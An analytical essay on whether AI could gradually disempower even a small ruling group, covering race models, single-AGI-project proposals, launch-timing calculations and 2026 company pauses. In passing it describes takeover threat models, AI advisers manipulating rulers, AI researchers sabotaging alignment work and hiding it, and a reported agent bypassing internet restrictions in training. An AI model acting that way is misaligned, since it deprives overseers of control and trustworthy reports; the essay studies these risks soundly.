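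In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income, a share that has barely changed in over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Most of the economy is therefore people making things for other people. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse to cooperate, and even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them.

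AI could end the state's dependence on its citizens. A government that taxed the profits of AI companies and policed the streets with AI would lose little by ignoring them. Firms and countries that kept people in charge would fall behind those that didn't. One institution also could not easily make up for the failure of another. If the state shared out the income from AI, for example, citizens would come to depend on the state when it no longer depended on them.

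People in such a world might be richer than ever but have less say in it, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Under absolute disempowerment, they would struggle to get food or land because AI systems could outbid them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress will continue without interruption while humans lose influence. This assumption may be wrong, because an AI economy that badly weakened states and markets might also disrupt the chip factories and power grids it runs on.

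### From most people to the people in charge

So far, the argument explains why rulers could ignore everyone else. That would strengthen their position, because their army could not mutiny and the public could not strike. Kulveit and colleagues need a further step to show that the rulers would lose power too, and they spend only a few paragraphs on it.

They note that most of the debate is about power passing to a small group of people, and argue that much of that power might pass to AI systems instead. AI would work too fast, and at too large and complex a scale, for anyone to oversee, and some systems might in effect own themselves. Politicians would ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means, until the important decisions were "disconnected from citizens and even politicians". Governments might come to treat human judgement as a source of delay or a security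 risk and design their procedures to avoid it.

These passages describe rulers who have stopped making decisions, but they don't explain why a ruler who noticed this could not start again. The main pressure in the paper is competition between firms and between countries, which a secure monopolist would not face. Kulveit and colleagues even list obedience as a reason states will adopt AI, since systems that a government successfully controlled would not build their own power bases.

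David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of the paper, discussed this gap in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. He said that the human owners of a vast machine economy might resemble a "useless head of state" who doesn't understand the country. But he called this one of the fuzzier parts of the argument and acknowledged that he had no decisive account of why the owners would not go on collecting a small rent forever. He is still pessimistic overall, and puts the chance that much of what humanity values is destroyed by 2100 at 70 to 80%.

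### Would a few dozen leaders let it happen?

Tom Davidson, co-author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, made this gap his main objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes he wrote after a couple of days with the paper. He accepts that ordinary citizens could lose their influence but doubts that the people at the top would. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and he thinks a few dozen people control them. If those people had solved alignment, they could ask truthful AI advisers far smarter than themselves where current policies were leading.

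Once leaders knew they were about to lose everything, they would have a strong reason to stop, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier because each can punish cheating the next time. Davidson suggests that if cooperation still failed, leaders could stay in a bunker while their AI delegates competed on the surface, then take charge of whatever the delegates had won.

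He guesses, without a calculation, that everybody losing power even though alignment is solved is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The objection also depends on leaders keeping their advisers truthful, and Mao's treatment of Peng Dehuai is a reason to doubt that they all would.

Davidson also tried to write the best case for the other side. In his version, about twenty companies sell advanced AI, several power blocs compete, and hundreds of executives and officials would have to agree on any change of course. Customers prefer AI that doesn't tell them unpleasant truths. Ideologies that welcome AI as humanity's successor spread because they make people feel better about what they are already doing. Countries can't agree on limits because one country's AI can't verify another's without inspecting its training, which neither government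 allows. Davidson found this case more convincing than he had expected, though he still thinks such a large cultural change is unlikely. Most of the conditions it depends on would be absent if ten people ruled, because they would face no competing companies or foreign blocs and each would have only nine others to persuade.

Ryan Greenblatt, who later helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, argued in the online discussion of the paper that leaders would not need to cooperate to keep power. He supposes that each powerful person has an AI that faithfully pursues that person's interests. Shareholders, directors and officials want to keep their power, so before approving a new way of running things they would ask their AI how it would affect their position, and choose something else if they would lose control. In his view, they could let AI make every business decision and remain in charge,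 because what matters is who ultimately gets to spend the profits.

Greenblatt still thinks AI could lead to terrible outcomes, including coups, bioweapons and takeovers by misaligned systems. He argues, however, that the paper's own mechanisms would not plausibly lead to total human disempowerment if each AI is loyal to somebody. He allows that, in principle, everyone's separate pursuit of power could do so much collateral damage that nobody kept much, but he sees no likely way for that to happen and thinks the paper doesn't describe one.

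Duvenaud called Greenblatt's objection obvious and said the paper had not directly addressed it. He accepted that aligning AI with its designers' intentions might be enough, but he still worries that cooperation may be difficult. He asks whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone becomes smarter. If several local governments were in an arms race and each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might end the race. They might also compete to be first to commit to an irrevocable threat, or the weaker governments might reject a complicated settlement for fear of how it would affect them later. These failures require two or more parties to bargain, so they threaten a divided world more than a monopolist.

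### Do leaders command their institutions?

Jan Kulveit replied to Davidson that the people who nominally head large institutions are often closer to being servants of those institutions. His example is His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, whose predecessors have collected customs since about the thirteenth century. Kings once had a large say in what was collected and could spend the money. The authority still works in the king's name, but he now has almost no say in what it collects or how the money is spent. AI could likewise earn money on behalf of human owners who had no influence over how the money was earned or used.

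Kulveit asks whom a government's AI would be aligned to. If it serves the state as an institution, the state could run without any human holding real power, and ministers would rubber-stamp the AI's proposals. If it serves a particular person, such as the president, a republic becomes a personal dictatorship, which Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to resist. Davidson asks in response why officials would not foresee the first outcome and adjust the AI's goals.

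Kulveit's reply is strongest for leaders bound by a constitution, because the law already puts the office above its holder, and a president may have no right to change the purpose of the government's AI. It is much weaker for the ten, who have already established the personal rule that he expects a republic to prevent. Their AI obeys them, and nobody outside the group can forbid them to change its instructions.

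Kings are also a doubtful example of power slipping away unnoticed. One reader of Davidson's notes pointed out that Charles I was executed after he defied Parliament and that James II lost his throne. Later British kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully, having seen what happened to those who resisted. On this reading, the nearest parallel with AI would be a violent takeover in some countries followed by peaceful surrender in others. Such a takeover would require AI systems that sought power, as Parliament did.

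Duvenaud's other example is the English aristocracy. It owned the land and had the political connections, but most of the new industrial wealth went to other people. The ten would be better placed than the aristocrats, because they would own the new source of wealth.

### A contest between two teams

Even leaders who command their institutions might give up control to beat a rival. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment From AI*, Mowshowitz's long review of the paper, argues that at every level those who hand more over to AI defeat those who hand over less. He thinks that if humanity solves alignment, it will then face this second problem.

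A defender of the paper offered Greenblatt a simple model of the idea. Two teams of humans and AI systems start out equal. The humans in team A tell their AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The humans in team B ask for the same, but only if they are sure to stay in charge. Whichever team ends up with more power survives. The defender predicted that team A would survive and that its humans would no longer be in power.

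Team B is slower because people take time to decide. The same defender argued that once AI could simulate a human meeting in seconds, an organisation that waited hours or weeks for a real one would be committing suicide. On this view, even asking an AI for advice and then thinking it over takes too long.

Suppose that two teams start at the same size, and team A grows by 10% a week and team B by 9%. After a year, team A is about 1.6 times as large as team B. But the model's survival rule eliminates team B after one week, when team A is less than 1% larger. If team A had to be three times as strong to destroy team B, team B would have about 120 weeks to find a defence or make a deal. The alarming conclusion therefore comes mostly from the rule that the smaller team cannot survive.

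Greenblatt disputed this rule and doubted that team B has to grow more slowly. If its AI is aligned, it can make the same decisions as team A's AI at the same speed, and consult its humans only about what to do in the long run with the resources it gains. Keeping those humans alive would cost little, since food for everyone on Earth now costs around 1% of world output.

If alignment is not solved, team B has to spend time on it, and Greenblatt estimated how much that might lower its chance of winning. In the example, the winner takes everything, and team B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months ahead to three months behind. It stops for a month to work on alignment, with a 50% chance of success. It still wins the race only if it started more than a month ahead, which has a one in three chance. Its chance of winning with aligned AI is therefore one in six, compared with one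 in two if alignment were already solved. Greenblatt attributes this loss to misaligned AI and a careless rival, and would not call it gradual disempowerment.

The remaining disagreement is whether human control causes a one-time loss or a new loss every week. The table shows team B's share of the two teams' combined power in each case, if both survive.

| Time since the start | Team B grows 9% a week and team A 10% | Team B stops for four weeks, then also grows 10% |
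|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 38% | 41% |
| 2 years | 28% | 41% |
| 5 years | 9% | 41% |
| 10 years | 1% | 41% |

Nothing could grow by 10% a week for ten years, but slower growth with the same gap gives almost the same shares. Greenblatt expects a single delay, which would leave the cautious team with a permanent minority stake, and thinks that loss is tolerable. The paper's defenders expect lasting trade-offs between safety and performance, partly because checking that an AI is trustworthy may continue to take a lot of resources even when it is. A permanent handicap like that would reduce the team's share towards nothing even if nobody ever attacked it.

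A secure monopolist has no rival like team A. If staying in charge slowed the ten's growth to 9% a week, they would reach the 142-fold mark about five and a half weeks later than they otherwise would. Nobody could overtake them in that time, so in the model they have no reason to hand over control. The model could become relevant again if factions within the ten began to race one another, or if their own AI systems sought power and acted as team A, which would be misalignment.

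### Dependence that cannot be reversed

Even without a rival, the ten could hand over more control than they could take back. Dependence on AI need not remove the realistic way to regain control that Sienicki and Sienicki consider essential, but it can increase the sacrifices required until nobody is willing to make them.

Suppose that an economy starts out split equally between a part that people run without AI, which stays the same size, and a part that AI runs, which grows by 9% a week. Switching the AI off would eliminate half of all output at the start, 70% after ten weeks and 99% after a year. Suppose also that the rulers regard losing control as losing everything, and that switching the AI off would certainly prevent it. They should then switch it off only if they think the chance of losing control is greater than the share of output they would sacrifice. That threshold would rise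 from 50% to 99% over the year, even if the AI became no more trustworthy.

An aligned AI could make rulers dependent on it just by being useful, so they would lose more by switching it off. This dependence would harm them only if something went wrong, because they would never want to switch off an AI that always served them. Dependence therefore makes misalignment more dangerous, but it isn't a separate way to lose power.

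The ten could also switch to a different AI, as a city that depends entirely on electricity can still change its supplier. If they kept an older, well-tested model that could run 80% of the economy, switching to it would sacrifice only 20% of output, so a 20% suspicion of the newer model would be enough to act on. The spare would have to grow with the economy, though. If the economy grew 9% a week, a spare that covered 80% of output in January would cover only about 34% ten weeks later unless someone expanded it. A monopolist could afford the expansion but would have to keep paying for capacity it hoped never to use.

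Losing skills also makes reversal harder, but more slowly. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to stop investing in abilities that AI seems likely to replace, even before it does. If careers last 40 years and training stopped today, half the people with a given skill would have retired after 20 years and all of them after 40. After that, nobody could do the work or judge whether the AI was doing it well.

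This doesn't need misalignment either. A patient ruler could prevent it by training some engineers, judges and officers for work that AI does better, but it would be difficult to keep the training serious. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI in practice, argues that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with autonomous AI agents. An officer in such a team would keep the job and rank but might gradually lose the ability to do the work alone. The ten could discover this only by occasionally making some officers work without AI.

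### Decisions the ruler can only ratify

Duvenaud expects politicians to become "passthroughs" for AI systems. He thinks this might serve voters well in the short run, since good politicians already rely on advisers. *Who's in Charge?* similarly distinguishes deferring to an AI from being disempowered by it. A ruler who accepts ninety-nine out of a hundred proposals because they are good has not lost control, as long as the state would carry out a different decision if the ruler made one.

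The ten could test this by rejecting a few sound proposals each year, choosing workable alternatives and seeing whether officials and machines carried them out. An AI that quietly went on with its original plan would be misaligned. But the ten might also be unable to name an alternative because the proposals had become too complicated. This could happen without misalignment, since even an AI that honestly tried to explain the options might fail to make ten busy people understand them.

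The group could also lose control of decisions through the instructions it gives the AI. Duvenaud imagines a government whose officials use an AI slightly more capable than people but disagree about whether it should put world peace or domestic interests first. They give it a muddled mixture of instructions, which factions compete to edit. The AI ends up promoting the growth of one particular power structure, although nobody designed it to and it never disobeyed an order.

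A group that required all ten members to approve any change to its AI, as the committee in *AI 2027* does, would avoid some of that struggle but might be unable to correct a mistake. If each member independently had a 90% chance of supporting a needed correction, all ten would support it only 35% of the time. If six votes were enough, the correction would pass more than 99% of the time, but a majority could also more easily turn the AI against the rest. Under the unanimity rule, one member's refusal could leave the AI faithfully following the group's earlier instructions even though the other nine knew those instructions were wrong.

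### Advisers who change the ruler's mind

A ruler with full control of the state might still be open to persuasion. Kulveit gives the example of Elon Musk. He thinks anonymous accounts on X have influenced Musk's opinions, although some are run by people in India and Pakistan who have almost no money. Davidson replied that Musk remains exceptionally productive and that ideas which really ruined him would also have reduced his influence. Davidson also expects humans to own the AI systems that produce most of the culture.

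Another participant in that discussion compared AI advisers with Voltaire. The court of Louis XVI read him despite his hostility to it, because witty writers were scarce and few of them took the king's side. AI would make witty writing plentiful, so even if groups that wanted humans to stay in charge paid for only 1% of the AI systems writing for the public, their work might be as engaging as the rest, and people could choose the side they found more appealing.

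The ten would have a different problem, because one group would own all the AI systems and might train them in much the same way. There would always be more arguments, but they might all be biased in the same direction.

Whether this requires misalignment depends on how the adviser persuades the ten. An AI that manipulated them to gain power for itself would be misaligned. One that learned to say whatever kept their attention would be misaligned in a milder way, because they had wanted advice and its training had rewarded something else. If an honest adviser convinced them to hand over power, its alignment would not have failed, and some people would welcome the result. But the ten might not be able to tell an honest argument from a manipulative one, especially if the adviser understood them better than they understood it.

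Rulers might also hand over power without being persuaded to. In a reply to Davidson, one of the paper's co-authors suggested that leaders might knowingly accept a bargain in which they were rich and powerful for a hundred years and their AI then did as it pleased. The co-author expects competition to push people into such bargains, so a monopolist would feel less pressure to accept one. An ageing ruler who cared little about what happened after the hundred years might agree anyway. Power would then pass to an AI that had followed the ruler's instructions, without deception or pressure from a rival.

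### Can AI stay half aligned?

Davidson thinks that gradual disempowerment adds most to other accounts of AI risk if AI is neither hostile nor fully on the side of its owners. Such systems would do well on tasks that people can check but drift from what people want on other tasks. He doubts that this state would last, because disempowerment would take years, and in that time the rulers could set millions of AI researchers, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a human, to work on alignment.

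If the researchers were aligned enough to make some progress, each generation of AI would be better at aligning the next. If they were not, they might sabotage the work and hide it, which brings back the risk of an ordinary AI takeover. If each generation removed a tenth of the remaining misalignment, about 12% would be left after twenty generations. If each generation instead increased it by a tenth, it would be nearly seven times as large.

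Davidson names several ways half-aligned AI might persist. The researchers might do whatever earned them a reward, without solving alignment or hiding that they hadn't. He expects people would probably notice this, since nothing would stop them. Alignment might also become harder as AI grew more intelligent and took on more complicated work, so that progress never caught up. Or developers might know how to make AI truthful but choose not to because customers preferred flattery. The ten might make the same choice even without customers, if they preferred flattery themselves.

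One participant in the discussion of the paper suggested that powerful AI could look perfectly aligned in every test and go wrong only over decades. Extra research would help less against such a fault, because researchers would see no failure to study. A secure monopolist would have time to wait for the fault to appear, but waiting would help only if it avoided depending on the system in the meantime.

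In his interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud said he thinks the most likely future is one in which gradual disempowerment is partly complete when people fail at alignment or a faster takeover occurs. Gradual disempowerment would matter in that case because it removes people from the jobs that gave them bargaining power. A reader of Davidson's notes pointed out that if people remained economically indispensable, even fairly serious misalignment might not be catastrophic. Badly misaligned governments have survived for generations without killing most of their citizens, partly because they needed them. A misaligned system would likewise have a reason to keep people alive and willing to work if they held posts it could not fill, but if the ten had replaced their workers, engineers and soldiers, it could do without all of them and the ten as well.

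## Whether a secure monopolist can afford caution: the single AI project

A ruler who feared becoming dispensable to his own AI systems could delay building them if no rival would overtake him in the meantime. Some proposals for governing AI rely on the same reasoning. They would merge the companies that develop the most capable systems into one project under one or more governments, usually to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work.

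### Why racing teams take risks

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the case for fewer developers through a simple model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI.

1. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
2. A team's score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
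3. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
4. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that gives up a tiny amount of safety, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε ÷ µ, and beating a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in *n* where it would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

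s = µ ÷ (e × n)

or at total safety if this comes to more than 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − s, so it grows with the number of teams and with their enmity.

Armstrong and colleagues also model the cases where teams know only their own capability and where they know everyone's. The table uses their formulas with µ = 1, at which the largest possible lead in capability gives a team the same advantage as dropping every precaution.

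| What each team knows | Enmity | Risk of disaster with two teams | Risk of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Nobody's capability | 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Its own capability | 0.5 | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 0.5 | 42% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that, in their model, the risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows a rival is close behind has an extra reason to take risks. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but it reduces the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than precautions. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

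Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss a lone team, and their formulas assume rivals, but the payoffs in their model determine what such a team would do. It wins whatever its level of precaution *s*, so its expected payoff is *s*. It therefore takes full precautions, which reduce the risk of disaster to zero.

The model gives the simplest version of the argument that a monopolist can be cautious, but it assumes that caution is enough. Every team in it knows how to build a perfectly safe AI and lacks only the time. If the best possible precautions gave a 70% chance of success, a lone team that took all of them would still face a 30% risk. Delay also has no downside for a lone team in the model, whereas a real ruler has reasons to hurry besides competition from rival developers.

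However, a team doesn't have to be alone to be careful. When all teams know one another's capabilities, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A team with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 if the enmity is 1, but takes full precautions if the enmity falls to 0.3. In the model, better relations between rivals can therefore lead to full precautions, as a monopoly does.

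### What a merger would change

The proposal that has attracted the most attention is to merge Western AGI development into a single project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, examines how this would affect racing, security and the distribution of power.

With a single project, Western companies would no longer race one another, although teams inside the project still might. Hadshar and Davidson think this may improve safety less than it seems, because governments could regulate the race without ending it. Competitors also sometimes push one another towards safety, by scrutinising each other's systems or publishing safety research to look responsible.

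A single Western AI project would still have China as a rival. Pooling Western computing power might lengthen America's lead, which would let it slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal the American models or blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. The merged project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive. And if its founders had justified it as a way to beat China, its leaders might find it politically harder to pause, even with a comfortable lead.

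The race model shows how a hostile reaction could cancel the benefit of a merger. Suppose three Western companies and one Chinese company race with an enmity of 0.5, and none of them knows any company's capability, including its own. With µ = 1, the risk of disaster is 50%. If the Western companies merge and the enmity between the two remaining teams doubles to 1, the risk is still 50%, because it depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity.

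Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. Fewer people outside the merged project would have both the expertise to expose its faults and a reason to do so. A secret loyalty planted in its models would be harder to detect. The project would also work more closely with the US government and have less reason to sell its best systems to the public.

The project's designers could add checks, such as limits on political lobbying or a rule that many companies may sell access to its models. Hadshar and Davidson doubt these checks would last. Companies in a competitive market have to sell good products to survive, but a sole project would follow such rules only as a matter of policy and could drop them once it was powerful enough.

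They tentatively conclude that a merger would probably do more harm than good, mainly because of this concentration of power, but they stress how uncertain they are. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10% and acknowledge that the risk of AI takeover might outweigh their concerns. They also think that whether projects are good or bad matters more than how many there are. One possible compromise is a central project that trains and tests only the basic models and shares access to nearly the best of them with several private companies.

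### Projects designed to pause

In *An international project to develop AGI*, a working note for Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill tries to keep the benefit of a monopoly without giving one country the monopoly. He wants at least a short monopoly because it would give the developer "breathing space" as AI progress accelerated. He argues that even pauses of a few months could be extremely valuable, especially once AI systems could do research, because far more labour would then be available for safety work.

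His model is Intelsat, the international organisation that used to run communications satellites. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban all other training of frontier models.

The United States would hold 52% of the votes, so it could settle routine questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need support from two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders. The United States could therefore block a deployment but not force one through. The founders would hold separate parts of the encrypted models. Each would also have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres, though MacAskill concedes that the United States might refuse this.

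He tentatively favours such a project, though less than he once did. He now thinks it more likely that AI progress will accelerate only modestly and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment, either of which would make a monopoly less necessary.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, draws on interviews with experts to propose seven features that would make a project run by the US government less dangerous if one came about. She takes no position on whether a merger is a good idea. The main advantage she sees is that a single project could set one standard for when to stop, without the risk that a less careful company would gain from ignoring it.

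Under her scheme, any technician who suspected an imminent danger could stop a training run at once, much as any worker at a Toyota factory can halt the production line. Keeping the run stopped would require approval from increasingly senior people. The colleague who carries out the order to stop would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people.

The developers would also have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. They would do this before and after the main training, before using a model internally, and before giving it new permissions. A board of technical experts would have to approve each step by a supermajority, and Congress would give it the legal power to refuse. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks developers may be able to train very advanced models before anyone can write a convincing safety case for them, so she expects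 the project would have to pause. She also warns that when tests are inconclusive, the project might accept some risk of catastrophe for fear that an adversary would overtake it.

Both designs include people who can say no to the monopoly's leaders. In MacAskill's, foreign governments hold votes and switches, and in Hastings-Woodhouse's, a board empowered by Congress judges the evidence. The designs show how a monopoly could be careful, but they give much less reason to expect caution from ten rulers without such partners, because the ten could dismiss any inspectors they appointed.

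### How long a ruler would wait

A secure monopolist has no rival to fear, but it may still lose power or die before it finishes its work. The race model leaves out both this risk and the time that safety research takes.

Suppose that a ruler has built an AI system that would have a 30% chance of taking over if he switched it on today, and that safety research halves this risk every two years. In each year of waiting he also has a chance *h* of dying or being overthrown. He expects a loyal superintelligence to protect him from both, so he wants to be alive and in power when he launches it, and he wants the launch to go well. If he waits *t* years, the chance of this is

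(1 − h)ᵗ × (1 − 0.3 × 0.5^(t ÷ 2))

The first part shrinks as the monopolist waits, and the second grows. He should launch when another month of waiting would do him as much harm as good.

| Yearly chance of death or overthrow | Best time to wait | Takeover risk at launch | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 13.4 years | 0.3% | 98% |
| 1% | 6.8 years | 3% | 91% |
| 2% | 4.9 years | 6% | 86% |
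| 5% | 2.4 years | 13% | 77% |
| 10% | 9 months | 23% | 71% |
| 14% or more | None | 30% | 70% |

Every ruler in the table has a monopoly on advanced AI, but much caution makes sense only for those who are also unlikely to die or be overthrown soon. The four caliphs who followed al-Mutawakkil all lost the throne within nine years of his death. Rulers in that position would have launched advanced AI at once, however few competitors they had abroad. Age matters too, since a man of seventy has roughly a 2% chance of dying in a given year and a man of eighty more than 5%.

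Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies similar reasoning to everyone alive today. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live, and that a successful superintelligence could develop medicine that raised this to 1,400 years. If the only alternative were never to build it, launching would increase life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%. Waiting for safer systems is often better than launching immediately, but people die during the delay.

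Bostrom expects safety research to speed up sharply once researchers can study a finished system, then slow down as they run out of easier problems. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before fully deploying it. When he assumes the background death rate doubles at that point, the best pause gets shorter. When he assumes the rate falls sharply, the pause gets longer, but not dramatically unless people also give more weight to the distant future.

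*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* concerns the interests of existing people, not what a ruler would do, and its forum version acknowledges that it leaves out other factors that matter for the best timing overall. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom finds its case for moving quickly abhorrent in present circumstances. But even if the reasoning is immoral, a self-interested ruler might well follow it. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even riskier gambles than humanity as a whole should.

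The table illustrates why. If humanity faced a 0.1% yearly chance of destruction from other causes, it would do best to wait about 13 years and accept a takeover risk of 0.3%. The ruler with a 2% yearly risk launches more than eight years earlier, with a takeover risk nearly twenty times as high. He is being careful by his own standards, but everyone else would share the consequences of a takeover.

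How long he waits also depends on how fast safety research advances. If the risk halved every six months, the ruler with a 2% yearly risk would wait about two years, and if it halved every four years, he would wait about six. But if it halved only once a decade, he would wait just four years and launch with a 23% chance of takeover, because waiting longer would gain him too little. Bostrom also finds that very fast and very slow progress both favour an earlier launch. A monopolist might therefore give up on caution soonest when alignment is very hard, even though it would most need to be patient then.

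A group that cared more about its institutions than its members' own lives could wait longer. If members expected successors to carry on their work, they would count only the fall of the whole group as a loss. With a 0.1% chance of that each year and a risk of AI takeover that halved every decade, the group would do best to wait about 44 years. But each new generation of rulers would have to keep to the plan, and some would be old enough to want AI's medical benefits sooner.

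The calculation also assumes that the ruler knows the risk. With a 2% yearly chance of death or overthrow, he should launch once the takeover risk falls to about 6%, whatever its initial level. If flattering advisers persuaded him that a 30% risk was only 5%, he would launch immediately and believe he was being careful.

Tests could give the monopolist a better estimate of how safe the system is. In another version of Bostrom's model, developers test a system repeatedly as safety work progresses, and the best policy is to launch early if it keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. He notes that the tests' value depends on whether the people in charge let the results change their decision.

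### What companies did in 2026

No secure monopolist exists to test any of this, but AI companies made several decisions about caution in 2026 while competing with one another.

In February, Anthropic changed its rules on pausing development. According to Firstpost, Anthropic's earlier policy required it to pause or delay training more advanced models if their abilities outpaced its safety controls. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

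Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version of 8 July 2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates the measures it expects to take regardless of what other companies do from more ambitious ones that it recommends to the whole industry but won't promise to follow alone.

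Anthropic's move away from hard commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy is evidence that competition reduces the caution a company is willing to promise, as the race model predicts for a leader with a short lead. It is weaker evidence about a monopolist, because Anthropic also has commercial reasons to keep going, and a company may find it easier to blame its competitors than its investors. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and points out that the company had always been able to revise its policy.

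The old policy had another weakness, which a monopoly might not fix. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports Anthropic's argument that the policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. A pause would hurt a monopolist too, since it would delay new medicines, weapons and income.

Still, companies did pause some work. On 18 August, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside hacking evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

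In September OpenAI went further and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an agent that had bypassed internet restrictions during training, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. Reuters then reported that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

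These decisions show that companies can be cautious despite competition. The pauses with known lengths lasted only weeks, about what one would expect from companies with short leads. They also came after incidents became public, when customers, legislators and reporters were watching. A monopolist would lose much less from a long pause, but fewer people would demand one.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that companies accept outside evaluators on their premises, that the industry coordinate the speed of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Both acted alone only on the step that need not slow them down. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry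 didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model on its own for safety reasons.

Amodei, who heads a leading AI company, evidently thinks one developer can't slow frontier AI development alone, which supports part of the monopolist's argument. But he appealed for coordination among rivals, which would leave several developers able to check one another.

A company could also gain a large lead without any agreement. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* summarises the philosopher's view that a laboratory one year behind stays roughly one year behind while progress is steady. But the first laboratory whose AI began to improve itself rapidly could end up many years of progress ahead. Like 80,000 Hours, Ord expects this prospect to intensify the race beforehand.

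### How a cautious ruler would delegate

A ruler who waited would still have to decide what to hand over, and when. A cautious ruler could still use an AI system that is not perfectly aligned, just as people routinely delegate to doctors and financial advisers whose interests differ from theirs. According to *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025), whether such delegation is rational depends on how accurate the delegate's beliefs are, how closely its goals match the principal's, and its *reach*, meaning the options open to it but not to the principal.

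Handing every possible decision to an AI requires nearly perfect alignment, because the principal would have to agree with the AI's ranking of the options after learning everything about its beliefs and goals. Delegating particular types of task requires much less alignment, because the AI's better information can make up for some difference in goals.

One of their examples shows how close the choice between deciding and delegating can be. Alice may open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. If she decides for herself, she always opens it and gains 2 on average. Bob can look into another box first, which rules out one of the three values. If he wanted exactly what Alice wants, letting him decide would raise her average to 2.33. But Bob values opening the box either 4 more or 3 less than she does, with equal probability, so letting him decide gives her an average of only 1.92.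 Alice should therefore decide for herself, but she would do better to let Bob decide if his preferences were slightly closer to hers.

An AI's greater reach can strengthen or weaken the case for delegating to it. An AI that found a cure no doctor could have found might be worth using despite poor alignment, but it would also have harmful options that no doctor has. Herrmann and colleagues suggest learning by trial and error whether to trust a delegate with repeated, low-stakes tasks. They add that this works less well as the stakes rise, so a ruler could test an AI on thousands of building permits but would learn little that way about whether to give it control of the army.

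In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) study how to limit an AI that may be either aligned or hostile. Their example is a medical treatment that helps some patients, counted as +1 each, and harms others, counted as −1 each. The people in charge can fix the share of patients who receive the treatment and restrict the information the AI uses to choose them.

Suppose the treatment helps four patients in nine. If the AI can see everything and has to treat four in nine, an aligned system will treat exactly the patients the treatment helps, for an average gain of 4/9. A hostile one will treat only patients the treatment harms, for an average loss of 4/9. A planner who gives the worst case a weight of 5/8 and the best case 3/8 would do better to treat nobody.

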